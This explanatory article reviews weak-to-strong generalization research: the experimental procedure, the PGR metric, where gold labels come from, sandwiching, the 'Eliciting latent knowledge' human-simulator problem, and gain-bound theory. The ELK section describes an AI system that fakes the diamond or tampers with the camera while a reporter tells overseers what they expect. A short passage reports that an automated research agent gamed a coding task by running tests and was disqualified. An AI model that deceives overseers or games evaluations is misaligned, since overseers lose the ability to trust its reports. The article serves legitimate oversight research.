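# Human consensus labels as the ground truth in weak-to-strong generalization

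## How weak-to-strong experiments are run and where their gold labels come from

When researchers train a capable AI model on the error-prone answers of a less capable one, the capable model often becomes more accurate than its teacher. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* while studying at OpenAI how people might one day control AI systems that outperform them. They also designed the experiment that later studies copy.

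Every weak-to-strong experiment needs an answer key to compare the accuracy of its models. Machine-learning papers usually call this key "ground truth", but for most of the tasks in use it consists of answers that people gave, voted for or took from a textbook. A model that scores well against it may have found the right answers, or it may have found the answers people would give. The two usually coincide, but researchers draw quite different conclusions from the same scores depending on how much they worry about the exceptions.

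### Supervising something more capable than yourself

Developers steer current language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, or even whether it is safe to run, so the feedback would contain mistakes that training might pass on to the model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats this concern as close to practical, because models already produce vast amounts of code.

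A direct experiment would need a model that is broadly better than its human supervisors. The OpenAI team had no such model in 2023, so they used a small language model in place of the human (the weak supervisor) and a large one in place of the superhuman system (the strong student).

The student might outperform its supervisor even though training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. The argument for this rests on pretraining, the initial training on an enormous body of text that gives a language model most of its abilities. A large model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a piece of code works. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task people want done, and flawed labels may be enough for that.

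EleutherAI, an open-model research group, explains the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are evidence for the weak supervisor's quirky rules of thumb, which fit them better than the intended rule does. But the pretrained student starts with a strong prior for the intended rule, because that concept is more salient to it, meaning that the student learns it more readily in training. If the prior is strong enough and the training short enough, the student learns the intended rule instead of the quirks.

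### The procedure, step by step

The experiment takes an ordinary dataset whose items carry gold labels, the answers that the dataset counts as correct. It then runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the training items with their gold labels. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.) This model becomes the weak supervisor.
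2. Let the weak supervisor label the other half, which it has never seen. Its predictions replace the gold labels there.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those predictions. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on gold labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.
5. Compare all three models with the gold labels of a separate test set.

Burns and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiments on base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They turned every language task into a yes-or-no task. For example, a multiple-choice question becomes a set of question-and-answer pairs, labeled 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. The weak supervisor gives the student probabilities as labels, such as 0.7, rather than only 0 or 1.

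On the language tasks, the researchers also had to decide when to stop training the student, because a student that trains too long starts to fit the supervisor's errors. They chose the stopping point by how well the student agreed with weak labels on a validation set. They also report the higher scores from stopping when agreement with gold labels was best, but they call that cheating because nobody has gold labels in the situation the experiment imitates. For the same reason, the strong ceiling can be measured only in the laboratory.

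Converting the questions to yes-or-no items changes what some of the labels mean. Annotators who pick the best of three answers may think the other two are only less good, but the conversion labels them as wrong.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor matches the gold labels on 60% of test items, the student on 75% and the ceiling on 85%. The student closes 15 of the 25 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 15/25, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on the gold ones.

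PGR is a ratio, so it can take odd values when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report the supervisor, student and ceiling scores for every run. On grade-school math problems, with Llama2-7B supervising the larger Llama2-13B, the supervisor solved 5.8%, the student 6.2% and the ceiling model 7.4%. That gain of less than half a point gives a PGR of 0.24. On a set of everyday moral judgments, the same student fell from its supervisor's 79.0% to 67.2%, against a ceiling of 84.2%, for a PGR of −2.25. With another pair of models on the same moral task, the supervisor outscored the ceiling, so there was no gap to recover and PGR had no meaning. EleutherAI had a milder version of this problem when it repeated the experiment with small open models, and it set aside four datasets on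 which supervisor, student and ceiling were all practically perfect.

Researchers use the gold labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and to grade both of these models and the student. The student never sees the gold labels, but its score is the share of test items on which it matches them. PGR therefore measures how far the student has moved from its supervisor's rate of agreement with the gold labels toward the ceiling model's rate. The formula is the same however the labels were produced.

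### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues ran their experiments on 22 language datasets, a collection of chess puzzles, and the comparison data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person will prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions in place of the person's judgments. Student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting.

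The results were encouraging on language tasks, where students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even across the widest gaps between supervisor and student. This share grew with the size of the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. Changing the training objective raised it further. On reward modeling, the same procedure recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size. The chess results fell between those for language and reward modeling.

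"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concludes that weak supervision can bring out abilities that the supervisor lacks, but that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. It also warns that its setup may make the method look better than it is, since the pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the tasks, and since future models may imitate human errors more easily than the students in the experiments imitated the errors of small models. It leaves open why results were so much better on language tasks than on reward modeling.

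The published results do not show whether PGR varies with the origin of the gold labels. For confidentiality, Burns and colleagues replaced the names of the 22 datasets in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, so readers can see that students did very well on some tasks and badly on others, but not which tasks these were.

Later work has kept the design and most of the vocabulary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the gold labels "ground-truth" and reasons that beating the weak model in this setting could eventually mean exceeding human capabilities. That inference is valid only if the labels measure something beyond human capabilities.

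The score has also become a target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, whose team includes two of the 2023 paper's authors, set nine agents built on Anthropic's model Claude to raise PGR. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic reports that their best method carried over to new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. In a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Because agents now optimize PGR directly, the labels used to compute it matter more than they did in 2023.

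### Where the gold labels come from

Other groups had published the 22 language datasets over the preceding decade, mostly to test whether language models could do things that people find easy. Each group had its own way of deciding what counted as correct. The table gives examples from the language tasks, along with the two other settings.

| Dataset | What an item asks | What settles the gold label |
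|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this passage from a film review positive or negative? | Crowd workers' ratings |
| ETHICS | Is this excuse reasonable? Which of these events is more pleasant? | Crowd workers' votes |
| Social IQa | Why did this person act that way? | A question writer's key, plus a vote |
| SciQ | What is the answer to this school science question? | A question writer's key, plus one check |
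| HellaSwag | How does this passage go on? | The way the real text continued |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | Linguists' published judgments |
| WiC | Does this word mean the same in both sentences? | Dictionaries and similar resources |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of these two replies is better? | One labeler's preference |
| Chess puzzles | What is the best move? | Analysis of the position |

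Agreement among annotators matters most in ETHICS, which supplies four of the 22 language tasks. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues paid crowd workers to write short moral scenarios and other workers to relabel them. For the tasks on justice and on duties, five workers judged each item, and the item was kept only if at least four agreed. For the task on virtues, all three workers had to agree. For the task on well-being, seven workers ranked sets of scenarios by pleasantness, and a set was kept if a majority agreed on every comparison between adjacent scenarios. A justification counts as "reasonable" if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person offering it. Agreement therefore determines both the labels and which items are in the dataset.

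Discarding items that annotators disagree on removes a good deal of carelessness and ambiguity. It also removes questions that three people get wrong and two get right, but it keeps mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Any moral or factual mistakes left in the gold labels should therefore tend to be shared, systematic ones, which a model can learn as a pattern, rather than random slips.

Social IQa's gold labels come from both the workers who wrote the answers and the annotators who voted on them. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, had crowd workers write questions about everyday situations, such as why Jordan leaned toward Tracy before telling a secret, together with right and wrong answers. To get convincing wrong answers, they asked workers for the right answer to a different but related question. A wrong option may therefore be a sensible thing to say about the same scene,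 but it counts as wrong because people find another option a better reply to the question. Five annotators decided the correct answer by majority vote, according to *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024).

SciQ's gold labels depend less on opinion. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, collected 28 science textbooks, from elementary level to introductory college courses, and showed each crowd worker three paragraphs. The worker picked one and wrote a question that the paragraph answers. A second worker, who also supplied the wrong options, could reject the question for a false answer, bad grammar or too specialized a subject, and 92.8% of questions passed. The answers come from textbooks rather than a vote, and the textbooks rest on measurements, so many SciQ answers come close to independent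 truth, an answer that something other than human judgment of the item has settled. The key also doesn't always match what a typical person would say. When thirteen people took samples of the test with access to the web, they matched it on 87.8% of questions.

Still, people turn measurements into labels, and they can make mistakes. One of the first questions in the SciQ training set is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" The labeled answer is alpha decay, which matches the textbook passage behind the question. This is right for a source outside the body, because skin stops alpha particles, but badly wrong for one that someone has inhaled or swallowed, because alpha emitters are among the most harmful inside the body. A second worker who checked the answer against the passage would have had no reason to object.

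HellaSwag, CoLA and WiC take their gold labels from sources that predate the datasets. A HellaSwag item gives the start of a passage and several possible endings, one from the original text and the others written by a machine. The gold label is the original ending, so it doesn't depend on a vote. It does depend on what a human author wrote next, and a model trained to predict human text has practiced more or less this task. CoLA takes example sentences from the linguistics literature, along with the linguists' own marks for which are acceptable. These marks rest on expert judgment, often that of a single expert. WiC derives its labels from the sense distinctions that dictionary makers draw by studying how people use words.

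The reward modeling labels have the least consensus behind them of any task. Each item in the OpenAI data consists of a dialogue, two candidate replies and a label, which Burns and colleagues define as 1 if the labeler preferred the second reply and 0 otherwise, with no vote involved. Noise in individual preferences isn't enough to explain the low PGR on this task, because the ceiling model learned from the same preferences and was evaluated on the same test.

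The chess puzzles are the clear exception. They come from Lichess, and the gold label is the first move of the solution. Chess engines work out that move, so the label doesn't depend on which move players prefer. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it by playing the position through.

Some of the newer testbeds also rely less on human judgment. The chat data in Wen and colleagues again record preferences, but their other two tasks are to judge whether a solution to a math problem or a piece of code is correct. The coding labels contain so little human judgment that one of the agents could get the answers by running the programs against some tests, which would be impossible with Social IQa. Anthropic detected this and disqualified it.

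### How far the labels record agreement

Strictly speaking, only some of the gold labels record human consensus. The labels in ETHICS, SST-2 and Social IQa fit that description well. SciQ labels required agreement between two people and a textbook. CoLA labels may come from a single linguist. Each reward modeling label comes from one labeler, so it reflects human judgment but not consensus. HellaSwag labels record what somebody wrote, and the chess labels record nothing about people. Most of the remaining language datasets test reading comprehension, common sense or paraphrase recognition. The origin of one of them, a set of tweets with sentiment labels, is unclear because Burns and colleagues credit it to a paper about a different dataset.

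A weaker version of the claim is much better supported. On the language tasks, which produced the encouraging scores, nearly every gold label depends on a person who judged the item, wrote it or produced the text behind it. Dataset makers also prefer items that people agree on, because they want clean tests. The gold labels therefore seldom include an answer that would surprise a well-informed person, and scoring against them can't reliably identify when a model is right and people in general are wrong.

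EleutherAI points out that when people supervise superhuman models, someone will have to verify that a model has generalized as intended, which requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. In weak-to-strong experiments, the gold labels provide that signal, but on most language tasks they are themselves a careful form of human supervision.

Two prompts written for the ETHICS dataset show how easily labels for what most people believe can be treated as labels for what is correct. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the justice items, they asked, "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable to say?" Three years later, Burns and colleagues prompted their models on the justice items with the instruction to respond with 1 if the statement "is correct or just". The first prompt calls for a prediction about people and the second for a verdict, but answers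 to both are graded against the same gold labels. A student could earn a high PGR either way, so the score doesn't show whether a student that outperforms its supervisor has recovered what is true or what people agree on.

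## The case that human labels are a good enough stand-in for truth

One can accept that the gold labels mostly record human judgment and still deny that this matters. On this view, the experiment tests whether a student model can outperform a teacher that makes mistakes, which requires a known target that the teacher fails to reach. Competent people's answers can serve as that target, as long as the small model used as the teacher scores well below them.

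Burns and colleagues present their work as an analogy, and Anthropic writes of its own version that "the weak model stands in for humans". For an analogy to work, the relation between the parts has to carry over. A person who supervises a superhuman system will be less capable than the system and will mislabel some of its work, and much the same is true of a small model supervising a large one. Burns and colleagues compare the leap they hope for to going from a third-grade supervisor to a twelfth-grade student. A student who passes a twelfth-grade exam knows more than a third-grader could have taught, even though teachers wrote the answer key.

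The mathematics doesn't depend on where the target comes from either. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) show that, under the assumptions of their model, a student's gain over its supervisor depends on its misfit, the error that remains between the student's answers and the weak labels after training. Researchers can measure misfit without any gold labels and use it to predict the gain or choose between supervisors. The target in this theory can be any function the student is able to represent, whether it describes physics or popular opinion.

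### Practical advantages

Using a model as the supervisor also makes the research much faster. Researchers don't have to recruit labelers, so they can try an idea and see the result the same day. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study of automated research, a training run took less than two hours, and the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

Researchers can pair any two models, including small ones that take little compute to run, and can use any task that has an answer key. Burns and colleagues add that a method for aligning GPT-4 using only weak human supervision, or only the supervision of a GPT-3-level model, would make existing models easier to align, whether or not anyone ever built a superhuman one.

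Defenders can also point out that the gold labels never reach the student and serve only "for scientific and evaluation purposes", as Burns and colleagues put it. But the labels still influenced the choice of methods, because Burns and colleagues scored students against them many times during development. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. That protects against methods that happen to suit a few datasets, but less against methods that suit human-labeled datasets in general, because people also labeled most of the held-back tasks. The gold labels did even more to determine which methods survived in the 2026 study, where the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time.

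### Sandwiching

An older proposal applies the same logic to people. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to practice drawing out such abilities, and suggested a way to check whether they had succeeded.

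The method, called sandwiching, needs a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. In one of Cotra's examples, experts in economics or physics first fine-tune a model to answer long questions in their field. People who know very little about the field then try to match that model's performance, perhaps by training other models to explain technical terms and summarize papers, or by splitting a question among many workers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea back further, to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

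Sandwiching deliberately uses human judgment as its standard. Cotra set aside systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any person, because wins and losses already give it a precise training signal. Sandwiching is meant for "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, summarizing research or telling stories, for which nobody can write down a formula for success. The best available test of such work is often a competent person's judgment. Researchers who insisted on a standard independent of human judgment would therefore have to work mainly on the tasks that are easiest to supervise.

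Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full protocol, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts then compare the result with a model they have supervised themselves. The long-term aim is a technique that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, so that nobody needs the experts.

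The trial was simpler. Participants could chat with the 52-billion-parameter model but couldn't retrain it. Labels from the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY, replaced the experts. MMLU consists mostly of practice exam questions, many of which require specialized knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which wasn't enough time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

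| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, according to earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who could question the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust it on arithmetic, and they asked about each answer option separately to check for contradictions. But they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. At its highest level of confidence, the combined vote on MMLU was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide if the model were superhuman. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7%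 between the first and second halves of the work.

Bowman and colleagues left two of their ten participants out of the results. These two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the model, so they weren't weak supervisors. Whether a model is stronger than its supervisor therefore depends on who the supervisor is.

Sandwiching tries to improve the labels by letting participants interrogate the model, whereas the weak-to-strong experiment tries to get the best performance from a student trained on the labels it is given. Both measure success against what better supervision would have achieved, which remains the usual standard. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to users who want a piece of software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check the result. It aims to make their supervision nearly as effective as an expert's.

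### Above the supervisor or above everyone

Cotra argued that people will eventually want to supervise models that are more capable than almost everyone at almost everything, and that until then they can practice by having particular people oversee models that are more capable than they are in specific ways.

Several conclusions from weak-to-strong experiments depend only on the practice problem. One is that a model's answers can be better than the labels it was trained on. Another is that some training methods recover more of the performance gap than others. For example, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A third conclusion is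 that cheap supervision can sometimes replace expensive supervision. These conclusions would hold even if every gold label were a matter of opinion, because the student still ended up closer than its supervisor to a standard the researchers cared about.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reasons from beating a weak model to eventually exceeding human capabilities. For that inference to hold, the student must have correct answers that people lack, and training on human labels must bring out those answers rather than the ones people would give. Labels from competent people can't test either condition, because a human simulator, a model that predicts what people would say, could match them perfectly.

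Chess models trained on human games can play better than all the humans they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on Lichess games, using only players below a certain rating. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500. The researchers measured this in games against a chess engine, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

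The gain comes from how the models choose their moves. Suppose that *k* players choose moves with probabilities *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ. A perfect imitator learns the average of these, and if it picks moves at random according to that average, its expected result is

*R*(average player) = (*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)) / *k*,

which can't be higher than the best player's. But if the model always plays its most probable move, it is in effect taking a majority vote. Say that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the others scatter over a dozen poor ones. The voting model then finds the best move every time. If 60% fall into the same trap, however, the voting model falls into it every time too.

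This method therefore removes individual mistakes but keeps the ones that most people share. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the games. A rating of 1500 is also far below that of a strong human player, so although the experiment is good evidence that a student can surpass its human teachers, it is no evidence that a student can surpass people in general.

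Large pretrained students can also improve by drawing on knowledge that their supervisor lacks. The chess models had no such knowledge, so their limit doesn't directly apply to pretrained students. Researchers have to test separately whether pretrained students would also surpass competent people.

### Checks on the analogy

Burns and colleagues warned about easily imitated human errors and human-level answers in the pretraining text, and they proposed several checks on the analogy. The most direct was to have third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and see whether the results looked similar. They also suggested moving from yes-or-no questions to complicated generative tasks, and testing whether a reward model with a high PGR stays reliable when another model trains against it. Finally, they proposed testing their suspicion that prompting experiments are a poorer guide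 to the future than fine-tuning experiments, because prompting may benefit more from what the model saw in pretraining.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes one check on whether the results depend on answers in the pretraining data. An older image classifier, AlexNet, supervised models that had learned from images without labels, using a method called DINO. These students did significantly better than AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But people had labeled the test images, so the students were still scored against human judgment.

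Using children as supervisors would test the warning about imitation, because language models are trained on many human errors and may reproduce children's mistakes more easily than those of AlexNet or a small language model. But the correct answers to school questions would still appear throughout the pretraining text. A full test of the analogy needs human supervisors and answers that the student couldn't have learned from people.

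No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 experiment with children or other people as the supervisors. The closest substitute is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which compares training on human labels with a method that uses no outside labels. In that method, the model searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and in which it can predict each label from the rest.

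One of their tasks was to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. Each training item had one person's label, while the test used the majority vote of four people. A student trained on the human labels matched the majority on 65.5% of items, and one trained on the model's own labels matched it on 68.0%. The researchers don't report how often a single annotator agreed with the majority, so we can't tell whether the first student outperformed its human supervisors. The test also defined the correct answer as human consensus.

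Their other comparison comes much closer to a full test. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to pick the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the gold label is a recorded fact rather than a reader's guess. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right. A model that learned from gold labels got about 80%, and so did one that learned from labels it generated itself. The model had an ability that the annotators lacked, but it didn't make full use of it when Wen, Ankner and colleagues prompted it with the annotators' labels instead.

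This counts against the hope that a strong model will infer what its human supervisors intended, but it is a single, rather harsh test. The prompt drew on only 48 training examples, and the annotators had labeled just 53.8% of those correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Labels that poor gave the model very little information about the task.

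## The case that recovered performance is agreement with people

In most weak-to-strong experiments, human judgment is the target. The supervisor is a small model, and the student scores well by matching human judgment more closely than the supervisor does. When people supervise a model more capable than themselves, human judgment provides the training labels, and the goal is for the model to do better than that judgment. This difference is a reason to doubt that a high PGR shows that a student has found the truth.

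Suppose a student always gives the answer most people would give. The majority is right on 90% of some set of questions, and a small model agrees with the majority on 70% of them. If the small model is the supervisor and the majority's answers are the gold labels, the student matches every gold label, so its PGR is at least 1. If the majority's answers are instead the training labels, and the gold labels come from an independent source of truth, the same student scores 90%. Its supervisors also score 90%, so its PGR is 0.

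Real students are less extreme, but every language model has learned from human text. This may give it a human prior, a tendency to answer as people would, which would have opposite effects in the two situations.

| | Weak-to-strong experiment | People supervising a superhuman model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training labels | A small model | People |
| What counts as correct | Mostly human judgment | The truth, which people may not know |
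| Effect of a human prior where the supervisor is wrong | Pulls the student toward the gold label | Pulls the student toward the supervisor's mistake |

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the underlying worry before the experiments, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the model that predicted it would probably represent what had really happened, because it needed that information to make the prediction.

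People could try to get at this knowledge by training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter has access to the prediction model's internal state. Its training examples are cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answers. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- A **direct translator** works out from the internal state what has happened in the vault, and puts that into human terms.
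- A **human simulator** works out what people would see, and gives the answer they would reach from seeing it.

The simulator and the translator agree in simple cases. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its 2021 work, shows where they differ by comparing two worlds that look the same on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The simulator reports a safe diamond in both worlds, while the translator reports the theft in the second.

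If all the training labels are correct, both reporters fit them equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people have mislabeled some cases, the simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes and the translator doesn't.

Labelers who know more than the observer can expose some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the observer overlooks. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the wrong answer, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

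The same reasoning applies to gold labels. If a student matches experts where crowd workers fail, it isn't simulating crowd workers, but it may be simulating experts. Where the experts are wrong, a direct translator would score lower than a simulator of the experts.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, so their argument shows that a human simulator is possible, not that it is likely. They give one reason to expect the risk to grow with capability. A translator has to connect the model's whole picture of the world to human concepts, and this can take more computation as the picture becomes more detailed. The computation needed to simulate a person depends much more on the person than on how detailed the model's picture is. If training tends to find the solution that needs less computation, it could find the simulator.

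The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce a translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it also described counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. A simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among events that fit the footage.

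### Two limits of the experiment

Burns and colleagues cite the human simulator as a concern and name two ways their setup may make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be.

The first is pretraining leakage, since their models had very probably been trained on science questions much like those in SciQ. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit human answers already in the student's pretraining data. Abilities beyond the human level don't appear in human text, so a superhuman model would have to acquire them another way, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Such abilities may be harder to elicit, in which case a PGR measured on familiar tasks overestimates how much performance weak labels would recover on superhuman ones.

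Some of their results suggest that the pretrained students already had much of what they needed and that it was easy to elicit. On many of seven representative language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning on gold labels. In chess, where the models had read game records in pretraining, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students less accurate than the same model with no fine-tuning.

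The reward modeling experiments come closer to testing exposure directly. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the dialogues and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. They suggest that the extra text made the relevant concepts more salient. But they note that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned what a good reply looks like from examples that were a better guide than its supervisor's labels.

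The second limit is that future models may easily imitate people because their training text contains so many human mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them.

Burns and colleagues list the two limits separately, but both can come from the same pretraining text. Human answers in that text help the student when those answers are the target, and they make the supervisor easier to copy when people provide the labels. In an experiment with a small model as the supervisor, the text still helps the student but doesn't make the supervisor easier to copy.

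How well today's models can imitate people is less clear. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who reconsidered their opinions after reading Reddit comments. Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in predicting people's final opinions when they were told the initial ones. None could reliably predict the initial opinions, and all chose neutral positions too often. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) finds that models' answers to moral scenarios no longer consistently match people's answers when researchers reword the scenarios. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model whose developers claimed it could simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words.

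These results count against the idea that a model can already simulate any given person. They matter less for questions of fact, where a simulator would only need to know what people commonly answer. Fine-tuning on the supervisors' labels would also train the model to predict those answers.

### Putting consensus into the gain bound

The theory of Charikar and colleagues, which ties a student's gain to its misfit with the weak labels, makes the ambiguity precise. Their models output numbers, and the distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the data:

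d(*f*, *g*) = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²]

Let *w* be the supervisor's labels, *s* the trained student and *t* the target. Their main theorem is

d(*s*, *t*) ≤ d(*w*, *t*) − d(*s*, *w*).

The last term is the misfit, so the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least that amount. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Training minimizes squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only the last linear layer of a network.
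- Training finds the function in the set that best fits the weak labels over the whole data distribution, not just over a sample.
- The target is in the set. In other words, the student's features can express it.

The proof starts from the fact that training moves from the weak labels *w* to *s*, the nearest point in the convex set. Because the set is convex, the angle at *s* between the directions to *w* and to any other member of the set, including *t*, is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from *w* to *t* is then at least the sum of the squared distances from *w* to *s* and from *s* to *t*, which is the inequality above.

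Since the target can be any function in the set, we can put human consensus, *c*, in place of *t* if the student's features can express it:

d(*s*, *c*) ≤ d(*w*, *c*) − d(*s*, *w*)

The misfit doesn't depend on the target, so it is unchanged. For a linear layer without further constraints, the inequality becomes an equality, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) also shows. The student's squared error then falls by the same amount whether we measure it against the truth or against consensus.

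For example, picture the functions the student can learn as the floor of a room, with the weak labels 2 meters above it. Training puts the student on the spot directly below them. Suppose consensus and the truth are also on the floor, 3 and 5 meters from that spot. The squared error then falls from 13 to 9 against consensus and from 29 to 25 against the truth. The gain is 4 in both cases, so you can't tell from the gain or the misfit which one the gold labels represent.

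When people are the supervisors and the weak labels are human consensus, a student that can express that consensus fits the labels perfectly, so both misfit and gain are zero. The assumption that the student can express consensus, which lets the theorem guarantee progress toward consensus in the laboratory, therefore implies no progress beyond it when people provide the labels.

This result is about an idealized student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes earlier analyses for often assuming that the student can express the target, without explaining why the effect usually requires a larger student. Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which allows for a target slightly outside the set and a limited number of training examples, but adds error terms. A real student that trains briefly on limited data may also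 fail to learn some mistakes that it could express. Human labels contain careless slips as well as shared beliefs. Slips that follow no pattern are hard to express, so the student should filter out many of them.

### Which mistakes a student can filter out

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a similar condition for classification tasks. A student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose most mislabeled items have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same question, and the student tends to give neighbors the same answer. Copying a mistake would then mean getting many of the neighbors wrong too, which training discourages.

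This works well for isolated mistakes, but a misconception usually leads to wrong labels on neighboring examples too. People who think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun will give the wrong answer however the question is phrased. A student can copy that mistake consistently because no correctly labeled paraphrase contradicts it.

Whether a mistake is easy to fit also depends on the student. Lang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that labels a text positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only registers which words occur can learn these two rules exactly, and so does no better than the teacher. With a richer representation of sentences, a student can outperform the rules. A large language model has such a representation, but it may also already represent what people believe. It could then learn the rule behind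 human labels, including its mistakes, as easily as the simple student learns the two word rules.

Other theoretical work supports the general principle. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student inherits only the teacher's mistakes that it can express through its own main representations. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie outside what the student can represent.

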